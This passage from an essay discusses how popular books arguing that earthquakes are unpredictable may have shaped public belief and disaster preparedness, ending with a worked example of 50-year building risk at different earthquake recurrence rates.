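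In the United States, Bak's message, if it reached the public at all, also faced strong competition from press coverage and rumours that encouraged belief in earthquake prediction. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, so many people had heard that a larger one was coming that the California Institute of Technology issued a denial. In December 1996, a few weeks after the London meeting, the Los Angeles Times printed the headline "Scientists Upbeat on Earthquake Prediction". Charles Richter had complained in 1977 that journalists and the public rushed to any hint of prediction "like hogs toward a full trough".

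More recent surveys tend to cover other topics. The 2026 survey in Rikuzentakata covered how residents had responded to an official advisory, which does not show whether they think earthquakes are predictable. No published survey seems to cover whether people think the size of a large event can be known in advance, or where they got their opinion.

We can therefore only infer that these books influenced public belief. Citations, quotations and Gore's visit show that particular scientists, teachers and politicians took up the idea. Sales and good reviews would show that many people came across it. Neither kind of evidence shows whether anybody changed their mind, since a reader who already thought disasters were unpredictable could have enjoyed *Ubiquity* for confirming that view.

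### Whether the message did some good

The popular books can be defended on practical grounds, because a government that expects no warning of an earthquake has more reason to strengthen buildings. One that expects a warning may put its money into that instead, as Japan did for Tokai. Geller and colleagues made this argument about research budgets, and most of the popular writers reached a similar conclusion. Ramo wanted leaders to stop trying to prepare for every contingency and invest in health care, transport and education, which help in almost any crisis. In its summary of Ferguson's later book, *Doom*, the Belfer Center says that disasters are hard to predict but that we ought to be better prepared for them than the Romans were for Vesuvius.

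In a later interview with 3 Takeaways, Buchanan said that a few large events account for most of the total consequences. This point is probably more useful than the claim that large events are unpredictable. A planner who accepts it will not judge a flood wall or a hospital by how it copes with an average year.

It is hard to show that these books changed what governments did. Japan scaled back its claims about Tokai, but the Kobe earthquake and the failed prediction are enough to explain that. The case for strong buildings doesn't depend on Bak's argument either, because even a perfect warning a day ahead would save people but not buildings.

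The message can also do harm when it leaves out how often large events occur, because preparedness depends on that frequency. Suppose an engineer is designing a building to last 50 years. If a destructive earthquake strikes the site once a century on average, the chance of at least one in that time is about 39 per cent. If it strikes once in a thousand years, the chance is about 5 per cent. The engineer has to know which of these rates applies to the site, but does not need to know the date or size of the next earthquake. Someone who has learned from a bestseller that disasters are unknowable might reasonably see no point in paying for an estimate of that rate.
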